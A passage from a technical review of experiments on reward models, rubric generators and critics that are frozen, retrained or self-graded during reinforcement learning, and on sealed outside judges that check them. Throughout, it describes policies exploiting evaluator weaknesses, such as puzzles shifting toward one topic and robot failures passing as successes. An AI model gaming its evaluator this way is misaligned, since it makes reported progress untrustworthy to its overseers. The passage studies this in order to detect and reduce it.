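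Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained a model to write exercises for another model, the solver. They counted an exercise as useful if the solver got it right in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver is slow, so they trained a probe to predict usefulness from a frozen copy of the exercise-writing model. For programming puzzles, training on the probe's predictions raised the share of useful exercises from 10.1% to 20.0%. Training on the solver's actual results for 30 steps raised it only to 14.0%, so the frozen evaluator did not limit the policy over a short run.

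Wolf and colleagues point out that because the copy is frozen, the reward depends only on the text. The policy therefore cannot raise the reward by changing the activations that the probe uses, and the score cannot become undefined. The probe and the copy in effect form a small reward model, which also worked for a policy from another model family. With a Qwen model as the frozen copy, the share of a Mistral policy's programming puzzles that were useful rose from 5.2% to 9.6%.

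The arrangement leaves the other two failures in place. The probe for programming puzzles was right only about 65% of the time when useful and useless exercises counted equally. As the policy trained against it, the share of puzzles about sorting and ordering rose from 32% to 74%. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced that share only to 69%, and the share of useful exercises fell to 17.3%. Wolf and colleagues also warn that a fixed probe may become less accurate as the policy continues to change. If the solver were training as well, the exercises that suited it would change too, and the probe would become outdated for the same reason that a value head does when it isn't refitted.

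A frozen copy also limits the probe to distinctions the original model could represent. If the policy learns to recognise a new kind of error, the probe has no access to that knowledge. How often this happens is unclear. Prasad and colleagues found that their probes selected corrections about equally well from the trained policy's activations and from the copy's, so after 360 training steps the two models had not diverged in any way that substantially affected the probes' performance. But this comparison would not have revealed a new distinction, because a probe fitted to the old model can detect only the old ones. Engineers could replace the copy with a later checkpoint to gain access to new distinctions, but its activations would differ from those the probe was fitted to, so they would have to refit the probe or map it to the new representation.

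## Experiments that retrain the evaluator on the current policy's outputs

Engineers can retrain the evaluator on the current policy's outputs instead of carrying an old evaluator over to a new network. This practice, called *iterated RLHF*, is common in industry. It also helps explain why frozen evaluators fail, because labelled examples of the policy's new responses should correct the evaluator's misjudgments but do little to help it make distinctions that a network of its size can't learn.

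### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the loop on small models. Their policy had 410 million parameters and had already learned to imitate example answers. Their reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human labellers and served as the gold standard. Each round had four steps:

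1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold standard picks the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers train a new reward model on the comparisons. It always starts from the same small language model, with a new head whose weights are random.
4. They train a policy against this reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The reward model stays fixed during the fourth step, so the first round is an ordinary experiment with a frozen evaluator. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and varied three parts of the loop:

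| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | The newest round's only; all rounds' pooled; a sample from every round that keeps the total constant |
| Reward for the policy | The newest reward model's score; the average or the lowest score from all the reward models so far; the score of a single model made by averaging their weights |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original policy; the last round's final policy; a mixture of the last round's starting and final policies |

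In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the initial policy passed about 200. For comparison, choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only about 6. The policies could drift this far because the KL penalty was tiny (β = 0.0001). In the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the initial policy kept a positive gold score even at such large divergences, whichever comparisons the reward model had learned from. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

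Each round narrowed the gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score, but the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. To look beyond the averages, Wolf and colleagues rescaled both sets of scores to the same mean and variance, then compared their full distributions using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again once the policy had gone well beyond the kind of response in the reward model's training data, and this happened fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore made the score reliable for a wider range of responses, but the policy could still move outside that range.

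The choice of starting policy also had a large effect. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round despite the new reward model, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With comparisons sampled the same way, a policy that restarted each round improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to the continued policy producing similar responses after long training, which gave the new reward model few distinct responses to compare. Mixing the weights of old and new policies improved the average result but didn't recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

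### Fresh data or a larger evaluator

The runs that used only the newest comparisons are the most informative about the cause. Their fourth-round reward model had the same size, starting weights and number of comparisons as their first, but the responses in those comparisons came from a policy that had already trained against a reward model. That change was enough to keep the gold score positive. A network with 70 million parameters could therefore learn to score such responses adequately from labelled examples, which suggests that the first reward model had misjudged them.

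This inference has a gap, because retraining changed the whole network and may have added new distinctions between responses as well as improving the scores of responses it already represented differently. If a reward model represents two responses identically, the pair adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss whichever response is labelled better. Changing only the head cannot reduce this loss, but training can adjust the earlier layers until the two representations differ. In either case, the network had lacked data, not capacity, since another network of the same size learned what was needed.

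The first reward model also had only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Pooling gave the fourth reward model 4,000. An evaluator already trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons might gain less from retraining.

The 160-million-parameter reward models consistently led to higher gold scores than the smaller ones. The improvement was greatest when the policy trained on the average or the lowest score from several reward models, and by the fourth round those runs came close to the runs with pooled data. The smaller models may have been unable to make some distinctions, but a larger model also has more knowledge from pretraining and usually learns more from each comparison, so more data might have let the smaller ones catch up.

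In another experiment, size hardly mattered. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, trained a policy with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a set of passages. They kept updating the evaluator as the policy trained and varied only the evaluator's size:

| Evaluator's parameters | Policy's correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 42.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 42.4 |
| 4 billion | 42.8 |
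| 8 billion | 42.0 |

The test had 500 questions, so the best and worst results differ by four answers. An evaluator with about a seventh of the policy's parameters kept up with the policy. Judging whether a search or an answer is sensible may not require distinctions that a small model can't make. On harder material, such as the competition proofs in *Hard2Verify*, the evaluator's capability made a large difference. Evaluator size probably matters when a task requires finer distinctions, so a general rule about the ratio of policy size to evaluator size seems unlikely.

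Would the loop of retraining ever settle? Wolf and colleagues borrow a definition from the theory of performative prediction, which studies predictions that change what they predict. Let *D*(φ) be the distribution of labelled responses from a policy trained against a reward model with parameters φ, and let ℓ be the training loss. A reward model φ* is *stable* if

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\varphi^*)}\big[\ell(z;\varphi)\big]$$

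A reward model is at a fixed point if retraining it on the outputs of the policy it produced gives back the same reward model. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the policy's outputs change only gradually with the reward model. Wolf and colleagues note that the last condition generally fails, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy.

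Even if repeated retraining reached a stable point, the reward model could still be inaccurate. If it can't learn to distinguish sound proofs from convincing fakes, retraining it on more of both changes it little, so the loop settles without correcting the error.

### Old and current evaluators compared

Wolf and colleagues' later rounds had newer data and, in the best runs, more of it. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) separates two questions that such a loop mixes together: whether an evaluator learns more from the current policy's outputs than from old ones, and whether the policy learns more from a current evaluator than from an old one.

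The paper starts from a practical difficulty: as a policy improves, its responses to a prompt become similar in quality. Suppose training moves a small amount of probability ε from response *y*ⱼ to response *y*ᵢ. The expected score changes by

$$\varepsilon\,\big(E(y_i) - E(y_j)\big)$$

where *E* is the evaluator's score. If all the responses meet every criterion in a rubric, each of these gaps is zero, and the policy learns nothing even if one response is better than the rest.

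DynamicRubric therefore produces a new rubric for each set of responses. A *generator*, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, reads the prompt and the policy's eight responses and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria. A frozen verifier checks every response against every criterion, and a response's score is the weighted share of criteria that it meets. Part of the generator's own reward is

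$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, p_m (1-p_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

where *w*ₘ is the weight of criterion *m* and *p*ₘ is the share of responses that meet it. A criterion that all eight responses meet contributes nothing, and one that four of them meet contributes the most. This reward has no direction, because reversing every yes and no leaves it unchanged. The generator therefore earns a second reward when its rubric puts seven older responses to the same prompt, which it doesn't see, in their known order.

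The comparison started with one generator and one policy, each trained once. The researchers then trained each a second time in two ways:

| Second round of training | With old material | With current material |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Learns from the original policy's responses; can get worse | Learns from the improved policy's responses; gains more |
| Policy | Learns from the first-round generator; gains less | Learns from the second-round generator; improves on all four writing and instruction-following benchmarks |

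The first row is good evidence that current outputs matter, since both generators had the same starting point. In the second row, the second-round generator was more current but had also trained for longer. A cleaner test would have compared it with a generator given the same extra training on old responses. But that training sometimes made the generator worse, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the result.

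On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the full method raised Qwen3-8B's win rate from 38.5% to 67.1%. Fixed rubrics written from the prompts alone by a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, raised it to only 58.5%. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the win rate rose from 22.7% to 67.1% with the full method and to 54.1% with the fixed rubrics. The larger model presumably had a richer set of concepts, but it wrote its criteria without access to the policy's mistakes. Tencent now uses a model trained with DynamicRubric to answer queries in WeChat's search service. That model increased searches and time spent compared with its predecessor, although this test didn't isolate the effect of updating the evaluator.

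In one of the paper's examples, a rubric misses a difference that its verifier can detect. The prompt asks for the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence, with a choice of ten answers. One response makes a reasonable estimate, and the other assumes an implausibly fast rotation. The untrained generator's rubric covered whether each response used the right formula, showed its steps, kept to the question and gave its answer in the required format. Both did, and both scored 15. After training, the generator's rubric included, for example, whether the response worked out the rate of rotation from the wind speed and the radius. The better response then scored 53 and the other 24. The same frozen verifier applied both rubrics, so better criteria were enough to separate the two responses, without a richer representation.

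But better questions don't remove the verifier's limits. On JudgeBench, a test with pairs of responses, the trained generator's accuracy was 50.3% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the verifier and 61.0% with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the paper's usual verifier, training raised accuracy from 36.4% to 57.4%. Some of that gain came from breaking ties, which count as errors on this test. Guessing would give 50%, so breaking every tie at random would also have raised accuracy above 36.4%.

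*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen and updated evaluators during training. Its method, PRIME, updates a process reward model on every batch of the policy's solutions, using only the correctness of the final answers as labels. The paper measured accuracy as how often a process reward model scored a correct solution from the current policy above an incorrect one. A model trained in advance and then frozen started with high accuracy, which fell as the policy changed. The accuracy of the updated models rose. One of these had started from the same model as the policy, so it did not need to start out more capable than the policy to keep up.

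### A rubric that goes stale while the model stays fixed

In all these experiments, training changed the policy's weights, so new distinctions inside the policy could have contributed to the evaluator's decline. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *When the Critic Falls Behind* by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their system, RuHarness, improves an agent by changing only its *harness*, the software around the model that controls its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules.

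In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system turns recurring mistakes into criteria. A judge that doesn't know whether an attempt succeeded marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. The system then ranks the criteria, partly by how well they separate failures from successes:

$$D(c) = P(\text{violated} \mid \text{failure}) - P(\text{violated} \mid \text{success})$$

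Both probabilities exclude attempts to which the criterion doesn't apply. Suppose agents fail to run their own scripts in 80% of failed attempts and 20% of successful ones. Then *D* is 0.6, and the criterion helps identify what needs fixing. If a new instruction reduces both figures to 10%, *D* falls to zero, and the remaining failures have other causes.

The ten best criteria guide the next changes to the harness. The system adopts a change only if it raises performance by more than a set margin on a separate set of tasks, so the rubric directs the search for improvements while actual task results decide what to keep. On a test with five kinds of task, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters achieved these success rates on tasks it hadn't seen:

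| Version of the agent | Average of all five (%) | Office work (%) | Programming problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 44.2 | 40.0 | 65.1 |
| Harness improved without a rubric | 45.8 | 44.0 | 65.1 |
| Harness improved with a fixed rubric | 44.4 | 34.0 | 57.0 |
| Harness improved with an updated rubric | 53.7 | 52.0 | 69.8 |

The fixed rubric raised success only slightly on the tasks used to develop the harness, from 54.6% to 56.5%, and hardly at all on new ones. Over the rounds, its criteria covered a shrinking share of the agent's failures, while the updated rubric's coverage stayed high. Success on the office-work test fell from 40% to 34%, but that is a difference of only three tasks out of 50, so it is uncertain whether a fixed rubric is worse than none. The advantage of updating the rubric is much larger than this drop.

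The updated criteria for office work became more specific as earlier problems disappeared. First the rubric required the agent to run the scripts it wrote. Later it required the agent to find out why a script had failed, then to confirm that the output file existed under the right name, and eventually to check that files existed before reading them.

The same Qwen model carried out the tasks, judged the attempts and proposed the changes, so the agent and its judge shared an ontology throughout. The fixed rubric still went out of date. An evaluator can become stale just because the agent no longer makes the mistakes the evaluator was designed to catch. This may also explain some of the decline in other experiments, even those where the policy's weights changed.

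### When to update the evaluator

Wolf and colleagues replaced the reward model only after thousands of policy updates. Three methods from 2026 adjust the timing: ARCO updates its evaluator after every batch, as does *EvoRubrics*, by Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), while RACE, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, waits until the scores stop being useful. They also differ in what corrects the evaluator:

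| Method | When the evaluator changes | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| ARCO | After every batch | Whether the final answer matches the known one |
| EvoRubrics | After every batch | Reference rubrics for medical questions |
| RACE | When many sets of responses get high and nearly equal scores | The order in which the old rubric ranked the responses |

ARCO's evaluator writes three criteria for each search or answer and gives the step a score *s*ₜ. It has no correct scores to learn from. Instead, training pushes the scores in an attempt to add up to the result *R*, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, by reducing

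$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2$$

If a correct attempt has three steps, the scores (0, 0, 1) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) satisfy this equally well. Frequent updates keep an evaluator current only on what its labels cover, and in practice this evaluator learned much more about the last step than about the others. Its scores for final answers separated successful attempts from failed ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.87, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for its search scores.

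Tian and colleagues found that ARCO's policies were 1.6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than policies trained with a frozen process reward model. That model also differed from ARCO's evaluator in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of updating. In a closer comparison, they replaced the criteria for individual steps with three fixed criteria for the whole dataset, and accuracy on one set of questions fell from 42.8% to 38.0%. The evaluator's scoring component could still learn, so this comparison tested fixed criteria rather than a frozen evaluator.

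EvoRubrics compares a rubric generator that is updated during training with a frozen version of it. The policy and the generator are two small sets of added weights on one base model, and a separate frozen judge applies the rubrics. With a base model of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the updated generator earned 36.6% of the available points on difficult medical questions, while one trained on the benchmark's own fixed rubrics earned 27.8%. A policy trained with the frozen generator scored between the two, so updating the generator produced only part of the gain over the fixed rubrics. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

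When an evaluator gives several responses the same score, it may have missed a difference between them, or the policy may have written much the same thing each time. RACE addresses which of these is happening, a question the other two leave open. Chen, Jiang and colleagues first looked at a system that alternated between training the policy and training the rubric generator on a fixed schedule. The share of prompts for which all responses received identical scores stayed between 27% and 32% for 800 steps, then rose to 44% by step 1,000, so regular updates did not prevent the loss of useful score differences.

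To find the cause, RACE measures how much the responses vary, using the share of distinct three-word sequences and the distance between the responses' vectors in a separate frozen network. If the responses are nearly identical, it ignores the prompt. If they vary but their scores don't, it treats the rubric as the cause and saves the best- and worst-scoring responses to train the generator. This is a sensible first check, though varied wording doesn't prove a difference in quality, and two responses can look alike but differ in one decisive step. RACE did better than the fixed schedule on all eight tasks in its test.

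### New concepts or new habits

None of these experiments fitted classifiers to the internal states of the policy and the evaluator, before and after training, to test whether a distinction had appeared in the policy's states but not in the evaluator's.

The policy in Wolf and colleagues' experiments was almost six times the size of the smaller reward models. It may well have represented distinctions that they couldn't, but it would have learned these in pretraining. In the most successful runs, it was also reset to its original weights at the start of every round, so it couldn't accumulate new concepts over the four rounds. Only the reward model changed from one round to the next, as it was trained on more of the responses that such a policy can learn to write.

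DynamicRubric provides the strongest evidence that a policy learned more than a style. Its training prompts were open-ended, yet its policies also improved on tests of mathematics, science and programming, where tone does not affect the score. But the original Qwen3-8B could already solve many such problems some of the time, so training could have improved its results by making careful reasoning more common, without adding any new concept. Sampling the original model hundreds of times on each problem would have shown whether the trained policy solved any that the original could not.

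ARCO's policies learned when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Training raised accuracy on one dataset from 35.4% to 42.8%, starting from a policy already trained to imitate successful attempts. A model pretrained on much of the internet presumably already had the concepts behind these habits. The agent in RuHarness had fixed weights and could gain only instructions and tools. On this evidence, a change in what a policy tends to write is enough to make an evaluator unreliable, whether or not the policy has learned any new concepts.

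### Labels that know the difference

Retraining would be harder if the policy did learn a new distinction, because a person or model has to label the new outputs. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the labels came from the gold standard, a model 100 times the size of the smaller reward models. Each retrained reward model could at best learn to agree with it. If the gold standard can't tell a sound proof from a convincing fake, its labels for such pairs depend on something else, such as clarity, and retraining teaches the reward model to judge them the same way. Developers whose policy is already their most capable model have no larger model to provide the labels.

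ARCO and PRIME took their labels from known answers, which remain correct however capable the policy becomes, but many tasks have no such answers. DynamicRubric used human-readable criteria and a fixed collection of ranked responses. Removing the ranked responses reduced the criteria generator's average accuracy on six tests only from 58.1% to 56.9%, while removing the reward for separating current responses reduced it to 52.7%. One likely reason the ranked responses mattered less is that the generator was already instructed to write criteria for which "yes" means a better response, so it could rely on what its base model, Qwen3-8B, had learned about good answers. That works as long as the base model's knowledge covers the differences that matter between the current policy's responses. In production, the developers also refresh the ranked responses.

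RACE shows what can happen when the labels come from the evaluator itself. Suppose the old rubric gives a flawed proof 0.90 and a sound one 0.88. RACE saves the pair with the flawed proof marked as better. If a new rubric's score for the flawed proof exceeds its score for the sound one by *m*, the generator's reward is

$$\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(0.02,\ 0.05)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

where 0.02 is the old gap and 0.05 is a minimum that prevents division by a tiny number. A new rubric that puts the flawed proof ahead by 0.05 earns the full reward of 1. One that correctly puts the sound proof ahead by the same amount earns −1. If the old scores were exactly equal, an arbitrary rule decides which response counts as better. The method can therefore sharpen a faint but correct preference, and it can sharpen a mistake just as well.

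DeepSeekMath-V2, a system that writes and checks mathematical proofs, uses extra computation on verification to label proofs that are hard to judge. Checking a proof repeatedly may catch errors that the verifier often misses, but it can't catch errors that the verifier always misses.

Ding and colleagues also trained a version of EvoRubrics without the reference rubrics. Its generator earned reward for separating the policy's responses, for covering different topics, and for prompting revisions that scored better under its own rubric. The frozen judge still applied the criteria, so the loop wasn't entirely closed. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model, as a share of the available points, were:

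| Training | Medical benchmark used in training (%) | Second medical benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 |
| Updated rubrics, no reference | 34.0 | 41.7 |
| Updated rubrics with reference | 36.6 | 60.5 |

When the evaluator was updated without the reference rubrics, the policy still improved greatly on the kind of question used in training, but it did worse than the untrained model on the second benchmark. Training with fixed reference rubrics caused almost the same drop on that benchmark. Only the version that used the reference rubrics and kept updating the evaluator improved on both.

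## Experiments that check a retrained evaluator from outside the loop

Developers who retrain an evaluator during training often also use it to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one. Any error left in the evaluator then affects the reported progress, so finding the error requires a measure that training hasn't influenced. Such checks are rare in robotics. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 self-improving systems for robots and vehicles in *Keep or Roll Back?*. None of them both reported complete results for every round and measured a case of the policy exploiting its evaluator. The researchers then built two training loops with an outside check.

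### Two loops and a hidden judge

In the first loop, a simulated robot arm learns to put groceries, such as a can of soup, in a basket. In each round the policy makes 300 attempts at a task, and a success classifier labels each one from its final camera frames. The policy trains only on the attempts labelled as successes, and the classifier trains on its own labels.

The second loop trains a driving policy on recorded scenes from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In each round, the policy proposes 20 paths for each of 20,000 frames, an evaluator picks one path per frame, and the policy trains on the picks together with examples of expert driving. The evaluator is a network that takes a path and the features of a frozen encoder and predicts a rule-based driving score between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues call it a critic, though it grades a complete plan, as a reward model does. Because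 the encoder is frozen, the critic's input keeps its meaning, unlike the input to a linear value head on a changing network, so the critic's score can't become undefined.

The researchers retrained the critic after each round in one of two ways. With *true labels*, they used the driving rules to score the proposals for 2,000 of the round's frames, then trained the critic on those scores. With *own labels*, they trained the critic to score its own picks above the other proposals.

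Each loop also had a *sealed judge*, whose data, parameters and schedule were hidden from the training process. In these experiments it was the true score on new cases rather than a language model. For the robot arm, the simulator reported whether the object was in the basket. For driving, the rules scored the policy on 16,685 frames from Boston, a city that no round trained on. The researchers ran the loops with either the sealed judge or the loop's own evaluator deciding which policies to keep, and recorded both sets of scores each time. The Boston frames were the same in every round, but when the sealed judge decided, the loop received only its decision on whether to keep the new policy.

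Let Δ̂ be the gain that the loop's evaluator reports for a new policy, Δ_in the true gain on the same data, and Δ_out the gain that the sealed judge measures. The difference between the reported and sealed gains, the *judge gap*, has two parts:

$$\hat{\Delta} - \Delta_{\text{out}} = \underbrace{(\hat{\Delta} - \Delta_{\text{in}})}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{(\Delta_{\text{in}} - \Delta_{\text{out}})}_{\text{transfer gap}}$$

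Suppose the critic measures a gain of 0.06, the true gain on the loop's frames is 0.02, and the policy's score falls by 0.03 in Boston. The judge gap is 0.09, of which 0.04 is judge error and 0.05 is transfer gap. A perfect critic would have measured a gain of 0.02, so the loop would still have adopted a policy that drives worse in Boston.

### Own labels against true labels

In the first round of the driving loop, the judge gap was 0.095 when the critic learned from its own labels and 0.045 when it learned from true ones. Judge error made up 0.070 of the 0.095. In each of three runs, the own-label critic kept the first new policy, which scored lower in Boston than the policy it replaced. The true-label critic kept none of the first new policies. Later, both kinds of critic mostly underestimated the gain on the loop's frames, so learning from its own labels didn't make the critic overestimate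 gains by a steadily larger amount.

The critic also worked poorly in Boston before any policy had trained on its picks. Its false-positive rate, the share of worthless proposals that it scored above its cutoff, was 0.164 on the loop's frames, 0.18 on new recordings from the three training cities, and 0.383 in Boston. The higher rate in Boston therefore came from the change of city, not from a policy outgrowing the critic.

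Refreshing the critic didn't repair this. In further runs that began from a published driving policy, the critic's rank correlation with the true score in Boston was 0.48 before the loop and between 0.13 and 0.44 after refreshing. The new labels came from the training cities, so they gave no information about what the critic got wrong in Boston. This is most likely a case of misjudged inputs, though only refitting the critic on labelled Boston scenes would confirm it.

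### Gains that don't carry over

The runs from the published policy also show the transfer gap most clearly. The new policies' true scores rose by 0.047 to 0.058 on the loop's evaluation frames but fell by 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. Evaluator error does not affect these figures. If the loop had used the true score on its own frames to choose which policies to keep, it would have accepted 8 of the 15, and all 8 drove worse in Boston.

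About 70% of the drop between the loop's frames and Boston appeared without a change of city. On new recordings from the three training cities, the same policies lost 0.045 on average, compared with a gain of 0.053 on the loop's frames and a loss of 0.089 in Boston. Before the loop began, the critic had ranked proposals almost as well on new recordings from those cities as on the loop's frames, so the policies' improvements generalized less well than the critic's initial rankings.

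Better training targets didn't solve the problem either. Starting from the main runs' policy, the researchers trained on the proposal with the highest true score for each frame. These proposals averaged 0.965, against 0.887 for the policy's own first choices. The resulting policies still lost between 0.008 and 0.108 in Boston, depending on the learning rate.

Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can detect a transfer gap if it uses only the policies' behaviour on the loop's own data. Their proof compares two possible worlds in which the old and new policies behave identically on that data. In one, the new policy is better by 0.05 on every new case, and in the other it is worse by 0.05. The rule has the same evidence in both worlds, so it accepts the new policy with the same probability *p*. It wrongly rejects the policy with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and wrongly accepts it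 with probability *p* in the second, so the two error rates add up to one. A more accurate evaluator, or one with a richer ontology, would not reduce that sum.

The proof assumes nothing about how the loop's data relate to new cases. In practice the two are often similar, and then a gain on the loop's data is good evidence of a gain on new cases. But the evaluator may score every case it receives correctly while the policy learns something that helps only on those cases. This transfer gap is not an error in the evaluator, and retraining the evaluator on more of the same cases can't reveal it.

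### Failures that look like successes

In the robot-arm loop, the hidden test cases came from the same distribution as the loop's own, so apart from noise, the judge gap was all judge error. In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of the new policy's 196 failures. In the failures the researchers illustrate, the gripper was still holding the can at the near edge of the basket when the attempt ended, and the final frame differed from that of a successful attempt by only a few pixels.

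Retraining hadn't caused this error. A copy of the classifier frozen before the loop began scored two of these failures at 0.96 and 0.95, higher than the retrained classifier's 0.73 and 0.88. The policy had begun to fail in a way that exposed a weakness the classifier already had, much as new agents exposed weaknesses in frozen reward models in Atari games.

In another run, retraining did cause the error. The attempts collected in one round included no failures, so the classifier trained on successes alone. It then accepted all 36 of the next policy's failures, while the frozen copy rejected them all. The original classifier could tell these failures from successes, so the retrained one had lost that ability. Retraining on fresh outputs from the current policy can therefore make an evaluator worse if those outputs are all of one kind.

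Replacing the retrained classifier's verdicts with the frozen copy's would have changed only 7 decisions across 114 rounds, and every run would have kept the same policy. This replay used policies that the loops had already produced, so it doesn't directly show what policies training with a frozen classifier would have produced. But the two classifiers never disagreed on more than 12 of the 300 attempts collected for training in a round, so they would have selected nearly the same data.

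Retraining mattered far more for PRIME's process reward model than for the classifier, probably in large part because the reward model learned from correct final answers. The classifier's own labels gave it no new information about success.

Over 45 decisions, the classifier kept one policy that was clearly worse and discarded three clear improvements. These errors did limited harm. The final policies succeeded 21 percentage points more often than the original ones when the classifier chose which policies to keep, and 18 points more often when the sealed judge chose. When the researchers also moved and rotated the target objects, the gains shrank to 2 points with the classifier and 6 with the sealed judge.

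To see whether a more capable judge would do better, the researchers tested five off-the-shelf models on the recorded attempts. All five rejected the 36 failures that the retrained classifier had accepted, but three of them accepted more of the 196 failures in the other run than the classifier did. The largest, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted 3% of those 196, compared with the classifier's 33%. Over all recorded attempts, however, it recognised only 69% of the true successes, while the classifier recognised almost all of them. Decisions based on its verdicts matched those based on true success in 26 of 38 rounds, compared with 35 for the classifier. A different cutoff would have made it recognise more successes but also accept more failures.

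### When the policy really improves

An evaluator can also hold a policy back by failing to recognise progress. To test this, the researchers started from a driving policy trained on only 5,000 frames and taught it to imitate expert driving on 20,000 new frames each round. The starting policy scored 0.638 in Boston. The final score depended on what decided whether to keep each new policy:

| Basis for the decision | Final score in Boston |
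|---|---|
| The loop's learned critic | 0.649 |
| Sealed judge | 0.674 |
| True score on the loop's own frames | 0.689 |

Eleven of the new policies were first improvements on the starting policy, and each gained 0.029 to 0.043 in Boston. The sealed judge accepted all eleven, but the critic accepted only one. In two of three runs, the critic never accepted a replacement for the starting policy.

The true score on the loop's own frames did best because these gains carried over to Boston and the statistical test used with that score accepted small improvements more readily. An accurate score was therefore enough in this loop, but in the runs from the published policy, the same kind of evidence would have led developers to approve policies that got worse. Developers need to test on outside data to tell which situation they are in.

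Huang and colleagues also tested a published reinforcement learning step on a real electric van. In simulation, the step had raised the driving policy's score from 0.861 to 0.904. In all six blind comparisons on a road with a left curve, the retrained version got further before the safety driver intervened, by 10.4 metres on average, but neither version completed the route. The policy improved on the road as well as in simulation, but six pairs on one route can't establish by how much.

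### Language models that grade themselves

In a *self-rewarding* loop, a language model grades its own responses and then trains on those grades, much like the critic that learns from its own labels. The evaluator's ontology can't fall behind the policy's, because they are one network. If outdated ontologies were the main reason evaluators fail, such loops should keep improving for a long time.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from its own grades. Let *J*(*f*) be the accuracy of a policy *f*, and let *f*[*g*] be the distribution of its answers after an evaluator *g* has filtered them. The *generation-verification gap* is

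$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[g]) - J(f)$$

A Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 53.2% of a set of school mathematics problems. Of the answers it then graded as correct, 57.2% were right, a gain of about 4 percentage points. Training on those answers passes this gain to the policy, and the process can then repeat.

The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. When Song and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem, the chance that at least one was correct fell. They suspected that the policy was converging on wrong answers that it had graded as right. They repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter policy and two fixed evaluators, one a 72-billion-parameter model and the other a check against the true answers. The policy's answers lost variety only when the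 model graded them. An evaluator's mistakes can therefore make a policy's answers less varied even if the evaluator is much larger than the policy.

In another of their experiments, the evaluator was fixed and the gap shrank as the policy became more capable. They attribute this to more capable policies making errors that are harder to detect. But more capable policies also have less room to improve. The Qwen-2 models in this comparison solved between 26% and 82% of the problems before filtering, so the strongest could have gained at most 18 percentage points. The comparison didn't adjust for this ceiling, so it is only weak evidence that policies outgrow a fixed evaluator.

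Self-grading hardly helped with trivia questions at any model size. Recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that doesn't know a fact can't supply it as the policy or check it as the evaluator. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, only the largest models gained. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to about 26%, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing.

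Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the plateau with a pair of equations. Let *U*_s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary responses and *U*_v its uncertainty about the responses it selects as best. Lower values stand for greater ability. In a simplified form of their model, the difference between the two drives all improvement:

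$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(U_s - U_v), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(U_s - U_v), \qquad \alpha > \beta$$

Suppose *U*_s starts at 1.0, *U*_v at 0.8, and α is twice β. The ordinary responses improve twice as fast as the selected ones, so both values settle at 0.6 and learning stops. A better initial verifier would lower that limit. Sun and colleagues found that a small amount of outside verification improved the final result, and that its timing made little difference.

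These equations were chosen because they fit the training curves, not because they follow from how networks learn. The measure of ability is the model's confidence in its own responses, so a policy that becomes confident in wrong answers counts as improving. The equations therefore explain why a loop might settle, but not whether the answers it settles on are correct.

### Rewarding agreement

Some methods use no grader and instead reward a policy's answers for agreeing with each other. Suppose a policy answers a problem eight times and gives 12 five times and 15 three times. Each answer of 12 earns a reward of 1 and each answer of 15 earns 0, even if 15 is correct. This reward changes with every update to the policy, so it never lags behind the policy.

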